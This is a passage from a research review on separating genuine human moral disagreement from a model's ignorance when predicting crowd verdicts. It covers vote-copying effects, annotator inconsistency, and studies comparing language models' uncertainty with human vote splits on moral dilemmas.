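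Predicting pairs may still help in practice. Foglia and colleagues trained a network on wind-tunnel measurements of a wing at four air speeds and tested it at a lower speed. Its average estimate of ignorance rose to about thirteen times the training level, but this varied widely between the five runs. An agent could treat a high estimate on an unfamiliar case as a warning, but shouldn't take a low one as reassurance.

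### When voters copy each other

The formula for V attributes any agreement among votes on the same case, beyond what the predicted shares imply, to the model's ignorance. If voters influence each other, some of that agreement comes from their influence instead.

Suppose that a community is evenly split on every case and the model correctly outputs 0.5. The first person votes independently. The second copies the first with probability c and otherwise votes independently. After one vote for "wrong", the probability of another is c + (1 − c) × 0.5, so

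V = 0.5 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.5 − 0.5] = 0.25c

| Chance of copying | Pairs that agree | V | Apparent disagreement | Apparent ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.025 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The last two columns use Brier entropy. The model has no ignorance in any row, yet its apparent ignorance rises with the probability of copying. Copying with probability c turns a fraction c of the real disagreement into apparent ignorance, and this also holds when a model is partly ignorant. The bottom row is the case Foglia and colleagues analysed, in which the second label is a copy of the first and the estimate equals total uncertainty.

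Users of r/AmItheAsshole can read other comments before they reply, so they can easily copy earlier verdicts. Members vote comments up or down, and after 18 hours a bot labels the post with the verdict of the highest-scoring comment (*Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, 2022). *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) argues that readers often take a comment's score as a sign of prevailing opinion.

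*Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) examines whether the official verdict on this forum sways later commenters. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports that individual judgments depend on both how controversial a case is and how certain the group is. If so, the chance of copying probably varies from case to case, and a developer can't correct for copying by subtracting a constant.

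The distortion may be smaller than the table suggests. If each user has a 20% chance of copying the top comment, two other users chosen at random both copy it only 4% of the time, and V is 0.01 instead of 0.05. Influence can also make mixed pairs too common, if people mostly comment when earlier replies have left out their view. Real ignorance then looks like disagreement. V can even turn negative, which in a large sample would be a sign that the votes aren't independent.

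### Trying it on moral votes

None of the three papers on this method reports a test on moral judgments. Johnson and colleagues used photographs, digits and the frozen lake, Ahdritz and colleagues used photographs and faces, and Foglia and colleagues used measurements of wings and drone noise. The closest work on moral votes is Lourie and colleagues' Dirichlet layer.

Moral judgment suits the method in some ways, because any number of people can judge the same story. Ahdritz and colleagues note that a patient's outcome, by contrast, happens only once, so no one can collect a second label for it. But if the total number of votes is fixed, collecting more votes per story means covering fewer stories, and Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how best to balance the two.

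The paired actions in *SCRUPLES* would be a good place to start, because a different crowdworker cast each of the five or ten votes on a pair, with no comment thread to read. For a model that outputs q for "the first action is worse", a researcher could pick two votes on each held-out pair, code them as 1 or 0, and compute

(first vote − q) · (second vote − q)

The votes are independent, so the average of this product equals the model's average squared error against the true shares, even if the model is badly calibrated. When q is 0.5, the product is 0.25 if the two voters agree and −0.25 if they don't.

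The gap that the BEST estimate left for RoBERTa on these pairs corresponds to a squared error of about 0.03 at an output of 0.5. Two voters should then agree about 56% of the time instead of 50%, a difference that would be visible in a few hundred held-out pairs of actions. To test the method itself, the researcher would train a model on pairs of votes, sort the held-out actions by the model's V, and check whether the product rises with V.

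## Whether a split vote is genuine moral disagreement

Collecting several votes on each case shows how much people's verdicts differ, but not why. The methods so far count all the variation as disagreement. Ten voters might split 6–4 because they have different values, but also because some of them read the story differently, lacked a fact, answered carelessly or copied someone else. The split could also come from chance or from a program mislabeling their comments. In one study that asked the same people to make the same moral choices many times, about two-fifths of the variation came from people contradicting their own answers. A split vote is therefore weaker evidence of different values than it seems.

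### Small samples and misread comments

The median Scruples anecdote has eight votes, which is too few to show how divided a community is. If every vote share from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, eight votes leave these ranges for the true share:

| Votes for "wrong" | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 21–79% |
| 5 of 8 | 60% | 30–86% |
| 6 of 8 | 70% | 40–93% |
| 8 of 8 | 90% | 66–100% |

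A 5–3 vote could come from a community that mostly approves of the act or from one that overwhelmingly condemns it. Estimating an even split to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 votes. Methods that learn from vote counts account for this uncertainty, but a soft label records a 5–3 vote as 62.5% and omits the number of votes.

Extraction errors add some false disagreement. Lourie and colleagues checked their text-matching rules by hand on 625 comments. When the rules recorded a vote against the author, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99% for votes against someone else. Votes against the author make up 29.8% of the total, so about 2.7% of all votes are wrongly recorded as against the author. If all of these were really votes against someone else, the rules misread roughly one such vote in twenty. An anecdote on which all eight voters sided with the author would then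 show at least one vote against the author about a third of the time. These errors can therefore make a unanimous vote, which has an entropy of 0, look like a 7–1 vote, which has an entropy of 0.54 bits, but they could hardly ever make it look like an even split.

### Missing facts and different questions

In the post about towing a car, fourteen people blamed someone else, one asked for more information, and nobody blamed the poster. The entropy of these votes is 0.35 bits, all of it due to the person who asked.

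Requests for more information make up 2.1% of votes, or about 2.5% after correcting for the extraction rules, which found only 78% of them. This probably underestimates how often facts are missing, since a voter who notices a gap can guess instead of asking. Two people who guess differently may cast opposite votes even though they would agree about either version of the story. Posters can also edit their posts in response to comments. Lourie and colleagues used the original text so that the model wouldn't learn from the reaction, but later voters may have read details that the model never sees. The paired actions give even less context, and the crowdworkers had to pick one of the two.

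A vote may also split because people are answering different questions. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) made this objection to Delphi, a large norm classifier, in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. In two examples from the Delphi developers' paper, the model classifies drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as bad and drinking coffee as a Mormon as something you shouldn't do. Talat and colleagues point out that the first answer is medical advice and the second reflects a religious rule. If half of a group judged whether the soy drinker was being foolish and half whether they were being immoral, the vote could split evenly without any moral disagreement.

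Delphi's broad approach has some merit. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that an AI system needs to respect legal and social norms as well as moral ones. For example, taking food from a supermarket's bin may be morally fine but illegal. An agent could reasonably want a warning about breaking any of these norms. But a single label for every kind of norm makes a split vote very hard to interpret. It would be better to ask separately whether an act is unwise, illegal, against a religious rule or morally wrong.

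### When people contradict themselves

Even people who understand a question in the same way may not give the same answer twice. Lail divides the uncertainty about one further rating into three parts:

variance = one person's inconsistency + differences between people + ignorance

Lail states this for numerical scores, but it also works for votes coded as 1 or 0. Suppose person a condemns a case with probability πₐ each time they judge it, and let m be the average of πₐ over everyone, which is the true vote share. If the model knows m, there is no ignorance and the variance is

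m(1 − m) = average of πₐ(1 − πₐ) + variance of πₐ

If everyone is undecided and votes as if by coin toss, the inconsistency term is 0.25 and the difference between people is 0. If half of people always condemn the act and half never do, the inconsistency term is 0 and the difference between people is 0.25. With one vote per person, both communities look evenly split. Lail considers it unnecessary to separate the two terms, because more labels reduce neither of them. The separation is indeed unnecessary for predicting the next vote, but calling the spread moral disagreement is misleading in the coin-tossing community, where no two people hold different views.

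The separation requires asking the same person more than once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. In their larger study, some pairs of patients appeared twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, with the layout shuffled so that people would be less likely to recognise them. The analysis covered 52 people. Stability is the share of the time that a person made their own more frequent choice. Its reported average and standard deviation are enough to calculate the split for the three controversial pairs:

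| Share choosing the more popular patient | Average stability | Total variance | Inconsistency | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.9% | 86.4% | 0.249 | 0.097 (39%) | 0.152 (61%) |
| 63.2% | 85.8% | 0.233 | 0.102 (44%) | 0.131 (56%) |
| 71.9% | 87.9% | 0.202 | 0.085 (42%) | 0.117 (58%) |

Most of the spread reflects lasting differences between people, but a large minority of it doesn't. On three other pairs, where over 99% of choices went to the same patient, inconsistency accounts for essentially all of the small spread. The proportions may differ for everyday verdicts, since Boerstler and colleagues designed the controversial pairs to divide people and only a small group completed enough of the study.

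This inconsistency doesn't look like carelessness. On the most evenly split pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They also changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of the same kind, found that 404 people changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Over the sessions, some came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been tired or have worked out what they thought, and Keswani and colleagues concede that choices alone can't show which.

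Other inconsistency may come from people who have no real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no settled view about. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from data used to train AI systems on human feedback, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, so the inconsistent answers did not simply cancel out. But filtering may also remove people who waver over a hard question for good reasons. It also misses people who consistently answer a different question from everyone else, such as someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

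Repeat votes can be combined with the pairs of votes from different people that reveal ignorance. Suppose a calibrated model outputs 0.5 for a set of cases. Two different people agree about a case 60% of the time, and the same person asked twice gives the same answer 80% of the time. The average of (first vote − 0.5) · (second vote − 0.5) is then 0.05 for different people and 0.15 for the same person. The total variance of 0.25 divides as follows:

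| Part | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | pairs from different people | 0.05 |
| Differences between people | 0.15 − 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Inconsistency | 0.25 − 0.15 | 0.10 |

Without the repeat votes, the last two rows would merge into 0.20 of apparent disagreement. The calculation assumes that people judge the case afresh the second time. If they remember their first answer and repeat it, they will seem more decided than they are. Scruples has no repeat votes of this kind, so nobody can do the calculation on it.

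Repeat votes don't distinguish different values from different readings of the text, but asking annotators for their reasons can help. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed 500 items on whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators explained their labels and, two months later, judged everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. A typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels, which are more likely to be errors than differences of opinion. Chew and colleagues also propose checking which annotators accept each other's reasoning, a test that would suit moral votes well. If the same pairs keep accepting each other's reasoning, this suggests distinct points of view, while items that confuse everyone suggest a difficult text.

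### Weighting votes by confidence and reliability

If some votes are more considered than others, a training target could reflect that. Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025), in *Subjective Logic Encodings*, turn each vote into an opinion, which consists of a belief b in each verdict and an uncertainty u that together add up to 1. For two verdicts, the procedure amounts to this:

1. Set u from the voter's stated confidence. A vote for "wrong" with u at 0.2 has a belief of 0.8 in "wrong" and 0 in "not wrong".
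2. Multiply the beliefs by the voter's reliability and move the remainder to u. With a reliability of 0.5, the belief falls to 0.4 and u rises to 0.6.
3. Convert each belief into 2b/u imaginary votes.
4. Add up the imaginary votes for each verdict, plus one for each as a starting point. The totals are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which the model learns to predict.

Suppose a fully reliable voter calls an act wrong and a voter with a reliability of 0.5 calls it not wrong. Both have u at 0.2 before any adjustment. Their votes count as 8 and 1.33 imaginary votes. The Dirichlet parameters are 9 and 2.33, so the target's mean is 79% for "wrong" and its concentration is 11.3. A soft label would be 50%.

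In simulations with ten annotators, these encodings recovered the true distribution better than majority labels or soft labels. On real data they matched existing methods, though Vasilakes and colleagues knew of no real dataset that recorded confidence, reliability and disagreement together. When researchers know nothing about confidence or reliability, they set u to 0 and reliability to 1, and the encoding becomes an ordinary soft label. It then treats the vote shares as certain even if only two people voted. This would happen with Scruples, which doesn't record voters' confidence.

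For moral votes, the weighting is also questionable in principle. If the aim is to predict what share of people condemn an act, a hesitant vote should count as much as a confident one. Researchers also often measure reliability by how well an annotator agrees with others, which can make someone with an unusual moral view look unreliable. Lourie and colleagues used such a measure to vet the crowdworkers who compared the paired actions, so some genuine dissent may be missing from those votes.

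### Texts that divide people

Some spread is predictable from the wording alone. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, studied three datasets in which annotators had marked the values a text expresses, such as fairness or loyalty. They measured how complex each text was, how emotional it was (its polarity), whether it was ironic and whether it named particular people or places, among other features. They then tested how much of the variation in annotators' disagreement these features explained:

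| Texts | Complexity | Polarity | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 2.0% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| Reddit posts | 4.0% | 3.8% | 9.7% |
| Tweets | 10.5% | 3.9% | 18.0% |

Complexity mattered most in all three. Annotators also disagreed more about ironic posts and tweets, and less about those that told a story. This fits the idea that some disagreement comes from texts being hard to read, though complicated texts may also describe harder moral questions. Most of the variation remains unexplained, and Falk and Lapesa had no information about the annotators' backgrounds or beliefs. Their annotators also identified values in a text, which is a different task from judging whether someone did wrong.

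Falk and Lapesa measured how well models' uncertainty correlates with annotators' disagreement. For RoBERTa trained on soft labels, the correlation was 0.25 for arguments, 0.41 for Reddit posts and 0.54 for tweets. For an ensemble trained on majority labels, it was 0.16, 0.29 and 0.51. On the arguments, models trained on majority labels were more certain about longer texts, while models trained on annotators' disagreement were less certain about them, which matches the human pattern.

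But text features explained 5% to 16% of the models' uncertainty about the arguments, compared with about 3% of the human disagreement. A model may therefore be using length or tone as a rough sign of controversy. Such a model could correctly predict that long posts divide people more often, but be unable to predict whether a particular long post does.

### When the model knows the voter

How much disagreement there is also depends on what the model knows about the voters. Suppose two communities of equal size vote on an act, and 90% of one condemn it but only 10% of the other. Overall, 50% condemn it. For a single verdict, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) splits uncertainty with the law of total variance, which also applies here:

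variance of the vote = average variance within communities + variance of the communities' shares

0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16

Giving a model the next voter's community reduces the variance of the vote from 0.25 to 0.09, and its entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. This makes more than half of the apparent disagreement predictable, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

Whether to call the 0.16 disagreement or ignorance depends on what the model predicts. If it predicts the share of people who condemn the act, 50% is exactly right and the 0.16 is real disagreement between communities. If it predicts a particular person's verdict, the 0.16 is uncertainty about who that person is.

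The pair method's result also depends on how researchers collect votes. If they draw the two voters on each case at random from both communities, the voters agree half the time and the method reports no ignorance. If both voters on a case always come from the same community, they agree 82% of the time and the method reports a V of 0.16. The model would then look ignorant about the act when it is missing the community's name. A missing fact, such as whether a roommate gave permission, can also change how much of a split counts as ignorance rather than disagreement.

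A model can also give a confident estimate for the wrong community. If 80% of the voters in its training data come from the community that condemns the act, it will learn that 74% of votes condemn it, and more votes will increase its confidence. An agent that uses this model in the other community will be wrong by 64 percentage points. Lail therefore treats disagreement as a property of a chosen pool of people. A developer has to choose that pool before interpreting the vote share.

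Real communities probably differ less neatly. *(De)Noise* (2024) cites findings that moral judgments about algorithmic fairness correlate with people's demographics and life experience. In the kidney study, Boerstler and colleagues also trained models to imitate individual participants. Models of two people agreed on 73% of all possible patient pairs, and models of the same person from two sessions agreed on 80%. Even models of a simulated person with fixed rules agreed on only 89%, because each session supplies little data. The voter's identity seems to explain some of the variation in judgments, but leaves much of it unexplained.

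### Pluralism or uncertainty about what is right

Suppose researchers removed all the other sources of spread. The voters know the facts, read the story the same way and would give the same answers next month, but they still divide evenly. Philosophers disagree about what this split shows.

One view is that a lasting split shows *reasonable pluralism*, a term associated with the political philosopher John Rawls. Thoughtful people can weigh the same considerations differently without anyone being mistaken. In the post about the affair, loyalty to a friend and honesty towards his wife both count, and there may be no correct way to weigh them against each other. Talat and colleagues make a related argument against averaging moral judgments. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight can be accurate because the ox has a weight, but they think it is a category error to treat morality the same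 way. They also regard dissent as essential to moral change, such as the abolition of slavery.

That example also supports the view that one side of a moral split can be wrong, since people who see abolition as progress generally think that slavery's defenders were wrong, not that they reasonably weighed things differently. Talat and colleagues themselves call discrimination against Roma people unethical even where most people support it. Their argument gives good reason to keep moral questions open to debate, but less reason to think that both sides of a split can be right.

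The opposing view is that disagreement is evidence that people don't know what is right. Steingrüber and Baum argue that uncertainty is the rational response when reasonable people reach different conclusions. If someone thinks it is obviously fine to keep quiet about the affair, they should become less sure when they learn that half of equally careful readers condemn it. Steingrüber and Baum apply the same reasoning to whether there is a single right answer, so they accept that pluralism may be true but deny that anyone can take it for granted.

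Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that there is a right answer and that each voter independently has a better than even chance of finding it. If that chance is 55%, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time. Votes in a large community should then split about 55–45. If the community stays evenly split, there may be no single right answer, as pluralists think, but voters may also do no better than chance on that question or share the same misconceptions. Steingrüber and Baum note that the theorem's assumptions are almost never satisfied in practice, so a vote can't show which explanation is right.

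The evidence on inconsistency also doesn't show whether people disagree because they are uncertain or because they have different values. The kidney study found a good deal of both wavering and firmness. Uncertainty can make people waver, but so can a conflict between two values when neither outranks the other, and people can be firm simply because they are overconfident.

On both views, a norm classifier's task is to predict votes, not what is right. It could predict the vote shares exactly while everyone involved remained unsure what to do, and no method for separating disagreement from ignorance measures their uncertainty.

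## How far language models' uncertainty matches human disagreement

The methods described so far need either votes or several trained models. A much cheaper option is to put a case to an existing language model a few dozen times and treat the spread of its answers as a vote distribution, or to ask the model how confident it is. In published tests, neither works well. Models tend to repeat one verdict on cases that divide people, and their stated confidence doesn't reliably indicate when they are wrong. But many of these tests used models that are now old, and most asked for the model's own verdict instead of a forecast of how people would vote.

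### Models trained only on clear cases

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) included an early test of whether models detect disagreement. Its ETHICS dataset has more than 130,000 examples and deliberately leaves out moral dilemmas. The section on commonsense morality includes about 11,000 long stories from r/AmItheAsshole. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only stories with at least 100 votes, at least 95% of them for the same verdict, counting each upvote on a comment as a vote for its verdict. They also collected about 10,000 short descriptions from crowdworkers and kept those that at least four out of five other workers labeled the same way.

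One test used about 1,000 contested stories, on which 40% to 60% of voters agreed, to check whether models trained on clear cases were less certain about contested ones. RoBERTa-large was more uncertain about a contested story than about a clear one 69% of the time, compared with 58% for BERT-large and 56% for ALBERT-xxlarge. Chance would give 50%. RoBERTa-large still judged 90.4% of the ordinary commonsense test cases correctly, so a model can be good at judging clear cases but poor at noticing which cases are contested.

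The filtering helps to explain this. At least 95% of voters agreed on every long story in the training data, so disagreement accounts for at most 0.29 bits of uncertainty about any of them. If a model outputs 0.5 for such a story, it has 1 bit of uncertainty, and at least 0.71 bits of that must be ignorance about which side nearly everyone took. On a contested story, 0.5 is roughly the right answer and almost all of the uncertainty should be disagreement, but the training data contains no contested stories.

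Filtering also removes the kinds of conflict that divide people, which makes contested cases unfamiliar to the model. Even a much higher score would therefore have been hard to interpret. The model might have recognised that people disagree, or it might have been uncertain because it had never seen similar stories.

Newer models do well on the clear cases. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that several exceed 90% agreement with human labels on commonsense morality. But RoBERTa-large reached about that level in 2020, so the result doesn't show that newer models are better at recognising disagreement.

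Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) found a more encouraging result in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They gave 28 language models 687 clear scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones, and most models were uncertain about the ambiguous ones. They asked each question in six forms to separate uncertainty within one wording from changes in a model's answers between wordings. Some models were uncertain even about clear scenarios because their answers depended on the wording. Others, including GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, had clear preferences in some ambiguous scenarios. The study compared two broad groups of scenarios, which is a much easier test than matching the vote share on each scenario.

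### One answer for every voter

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) made that harder comparison in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma, from r/AmItheAsshole posts made between July and December 2024. They kept only votes that the poster was or wasn't in the wrong.

Language models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text and, as Russo and colleagues note, often side with the narrator. To limit both problems, they used GPT-4o mini to retell each story without the forum's style. They then prompted the same model three times to check whether the retelling still looked like a post from the forum, and kept the 7.2% of stories that it never flagged. When they tested the retellings with human readers, those who read the retellings and those who read the originals largely agreed about the key facts.

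For each dilemma, Russo and colleagues asked each model for as many verdicts as there were human votes. The gap is the difference between the share of people who called the behaviour acceptable and the share of the model's answers that did. The temperature setting controls how much a model's answers vary. At 0, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer.

| Model | Average gap, temperature 1 | Average gap, temperature 0 |
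|---|---|---|
| All ten models combined | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| o1 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| o3-mini | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Mistral Large | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The best single models, all from OpenAI, had a gap of about 0.25. The dilemmas are spread evenly over five levels of consensus, from 50–60% to 90–100%, so the majority's share averages about 75%. A program that answered 50/50 every time without reading the story would therefore also have an average gap of about 0.25, as would a model that always picked the majority verdict.

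The real models' errors look more like the second pattern. The models came close to the human votes where at least 90% of people agreed. Where people were most evenly divided, the gap from the human votes rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the combination, and even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". Chance can't explain gaps this large, because a model that gave 32 random answers with exactly the right probabilities would miss an even split by only about 0.07 on average.

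This shows that the spread of a model's own verdicts can't replace a vote, but the model may still contain information about the disagreement. The prompt asked for an impartial moral evaluation, and a person can be sure that an act is acceptable while knowing that half the forum condemns it. Russo and colleagues also told models to answer as forum members of a particular age and gender, or with interests inferred from real commenters' activity. This didn't help much, with gaps of 0.29 and 0.27. They did not ask the models to forecast the vote share directly.

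They did narrow the gap by giving a model different values to consider each time. They extracted values such as honesty and autonomy from people's comments, estimated how often each came up for a given topic, and drew a random set for each prompt. This reduced the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas. The 0.05 looks almost too good, since chance error alone should be about 0.07 with 32 answers. The value frequencies also came from comments in the same dataset, so the method needs a test on new dilemmas. Even if it works there, it improves the vote distribution but doesn't show when the model is ignorant of the real one.

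Better reasoning may not solve the problem. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tried 60 experimental set-ups on three labelling tasks. Training models to reason by rewarding verifiably correct answers made them worse at predicting disagreement, while prompting models trained on human feedback to think step by step improved their predictions. Perhaps training on problems with one right answer makes models favour a single answer even when no single answer is right. But two reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, had the smallest gaps of any single models on the moral dilemmas.

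### Models that won't flip a coin

Models might seem more decided than people only because the question forces a choice. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding an alternative to choosing a patient. In their basic experiment, people and models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on their age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model went through the same 14 pairs 60 times. People went against the more common choice 17.3% of the time, while the rate for models ranged from 0.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). The other models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1.

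The models look as if they have less uncertainty than a single person, not just less than a crowd. In experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, people went against their own usual choice on controversial pairs 12% to 14% of the time.

Dickerson and colleagues then let respondents flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. People used this option across most of the pairs. The models rarely did, and rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped the coin more than the other models, but still much less than people did.

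Fine-tuning made models express indecision more often, but mostly not on the decisions where people did. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more from each. When a coin flip was one of the options, fine-tuning raised Qwen 3 14B's accuracy from 45% to 66%, about the same as a simple decision tree's. Before fine-tuning, none of the four models chose the coin flip. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their coin flips were on decisions where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the decisions where the person had flipped a coin.

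Part of this is unavoidable, because it is hard to predict when a particular person will be undecided. If people flipped a coin on a random fifth of pairs, a model that had learned the exact rate would still make 80% of its coin flips on pairs where people didn't. A person's indecision also differs from disagreement between people. In an evenly split community where every member is certain, nobody would choose to flip a coin.

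### What inconsistent answers indicate

When a model does vary its verdict, the variation is informative. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measured this variation by asking four models for 15 verdicts on each of 200 forum posts. It then tested whether the models changed their verdicts after small edits, a change in the narrator's point of view, or an added line such as "most people I talked to say I overreacted". To keep the two measurements separate, the study used one of the 15 verdicts as the reference for these tests and measured inconsistency on the other 14.

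The less consistent a model was about a post, the more often rewording changed its verdict. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 72B in between. Models were especially likely to change a verdict that nobody was at fault, which they did 54% of the time.

But a model that repeats its verdict may still change it when the story is retold. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96.1% of posts, yet changed 17.2% of its verdicts when the story was told from another point of view. Across all four models, such retellings changed 24.3% of verdicts even though the underlying conflict stayed the same, while small edits changed 7.5%. An agent that relied on repeated answers would usually miss this instability. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, were no more stable. Changes to the instructions flipped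 19.4% of their verdicts.

These results concern the models' sensitivity to wording and don't show whether the models are less consistent when human voters disagree. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), which uses the newer GPT-5 mini, provides weak evidence that they are. On average, 84.2% of voters agreed on the winning verdict in the 2,300 posts where the model's verdict flipped, compared with 88.4% in the 8,965 posts where it didn't. The difference is small, and the forum was also twice as likely to have blamed the post's author in the unstable cases, so lower consensus may not be what caused the flips.

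Differences between models may be a better sign of human disagreement than one model's repeated answers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human coders in 14 text-labelling studies. The models disagreed with people mostly on texts that also divided people, and the study likens disagreement between models to disagreement between attentive human coders. This challenges the view that differences between models reveal ignorance. If independently built models give their own verdicts and split on the same texts as people do, some of the apparent ignorance is really disagreement.

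### Separating the two on loaded dice

Lail, of the evaluation company Composo AI, tried to separate ignorance from disagreement in a recent model, gpt-5.6-terra, without access to its inner workings. Lail asked the model to forecast the whole distribution of labels. A norm classifier's task is closer to this than to giving a verdict.

The method turns the model's forecast into imaginary votes and adds them to any real ones. If a forecast of 60% for "wrong" has a weight of five votes and one of four real voters says "wrong", the estimated share becomes 44%, with a concentration of 9. A regression on labelled items sets the weight, which Lail calls trust. The regression uses clues such as how closely an item resembles labelled ones, so an unfamiliar item should get less trust. The usual entropy formula then splits the uncertainty.

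To test this against a known truth, Lail used 500 imaginary three-sided dice with descriptions, some of which revealed nothing about a die's bias and others almost everything. The model forecast the results of 100 rolls from the description, and the method also used the results of between zero and ten actual rolls. The rolls stand for votes, so a fair die corresponds to an evenly divided community. The table shows the rank correlation between each estimate and the truth.

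| Estimate | Correlation with true disagreement | Correlation with true error |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Ignorance | 0.08 | 0.66 |

Each estimate tracked its own target and barely tracked the other. As the number of rolls increased, estimated ignorance fell by almost three-quarters while estimated disagreement hardly changed, as they should. But the regression's inputs included a label giving each description's level of information, out of four, and an agent facing a moral question would not have that label. Total uncertainty also correlated with error at 0.57, not far below 0.66. This is because the model predicted equal odds for the three faces when it had no information, so high total uncertainty usually indicated ignorance.

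Lail also prompted the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100. In the next table, error ranges from 0 (a perfect forecast) to 2 (a completely wrong one).

| Information about the die | Average error | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak (the die is weighted) | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Some indication of direction | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

(Lail's appendix gives 0.41 for the third error.) The model was most confident when it had no information, and it had little confidence in its nearly perfect forecasts. It may have been confident that equal odds were the best guess about an unknown die, which would be reasonable. An agent that treated 90.9 as a sign of knowledge would still be badly misled.

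### Choosing which items to label

Lail's second experiment used ChaosNLI. The method had access to half of each sentence pair's 100 labels, and the other half served as the test. The model's forecasts had an average error of 0.458, while two sets of 50 people differed by 0.158. Its stated confidence averaged 90.3, and both that confidence and the entropy of its forecast correlated at most weakly with its error.

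Each item began with zero to ten labels. To find where additional labels would help most, each rule picked the 10% of items it ranked highest. The table shows how much error the new labels removed in total across these 311 items.

| Rule for picking items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Most estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| At random | 8.3 |
| Most total uncertainty | 8.2 |
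| Least stated confidence | 8.1 |

Picking items by estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than picking by total uncertainty, which did no better than picking at random. This supports the idea that labels are wasted on items where the model already predicts that people will disagree. But picking the items with the fewest labels worked about as well as estimating ignorance. The evidence is also weaker than it looks from the table. Lail had planned to test a closely related measure, which reduced error by 12.7, and that measure's advantage over total uncertainty could have been due to chance.

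Counting labels worked so well because the regression gave nearly every forecast the same trust, worth about five votes. The sentence pairs were all about equally familiar to the model, so only their label counts varied. A norm classifier's user can't rely on label counts, because nobody has voted on the new cases an agent meets. Only the trust could distinguish a familiar case from an unfamiliar one, and ChaosNLI couldn't test whether it does. Lail notes that no public dataset has both many labels per item and real differences in how familiar the items are to the model.

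### Confidence in a deployed moderation system

In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a commercial model that companies can use to moderate comments. The model returns a probability instead of text, and its vendor advertises these probabilities as calibrated. Yadav ran it on 142,658 comments, each with a known share of human raters who found it toxic. Judging an insult or a sarcastic remark involves contested values, as moral judgment does, though toxicity isn't the same as moral wrongness.

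The model's uncertainty, measured by how close its output was to 0.5, had almost no correlation with the raters' disagreement (−0.04). When a comment from the most disputed quarter was paired with one from the rest, the model was more uncertain about the disputed comment 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. When the model gave a 97% probability that a comment was toxic, only 49% of raters agreed on average.

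Yadav then asked the model six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was a threat or an insult, and averaged the uncertainty of the answers. This picked out disputed comments 75% of the time. But three questions about sarcasm, coded language and personal targets scored only 52%, and the original six also scored 52% on a different dataset about hate speech. The method seems to work only when the questions match what people disagree about. For moral cases, a developer might ask about dishonesty, harm and unfairness, but would need votes to check whether those are the right questions.

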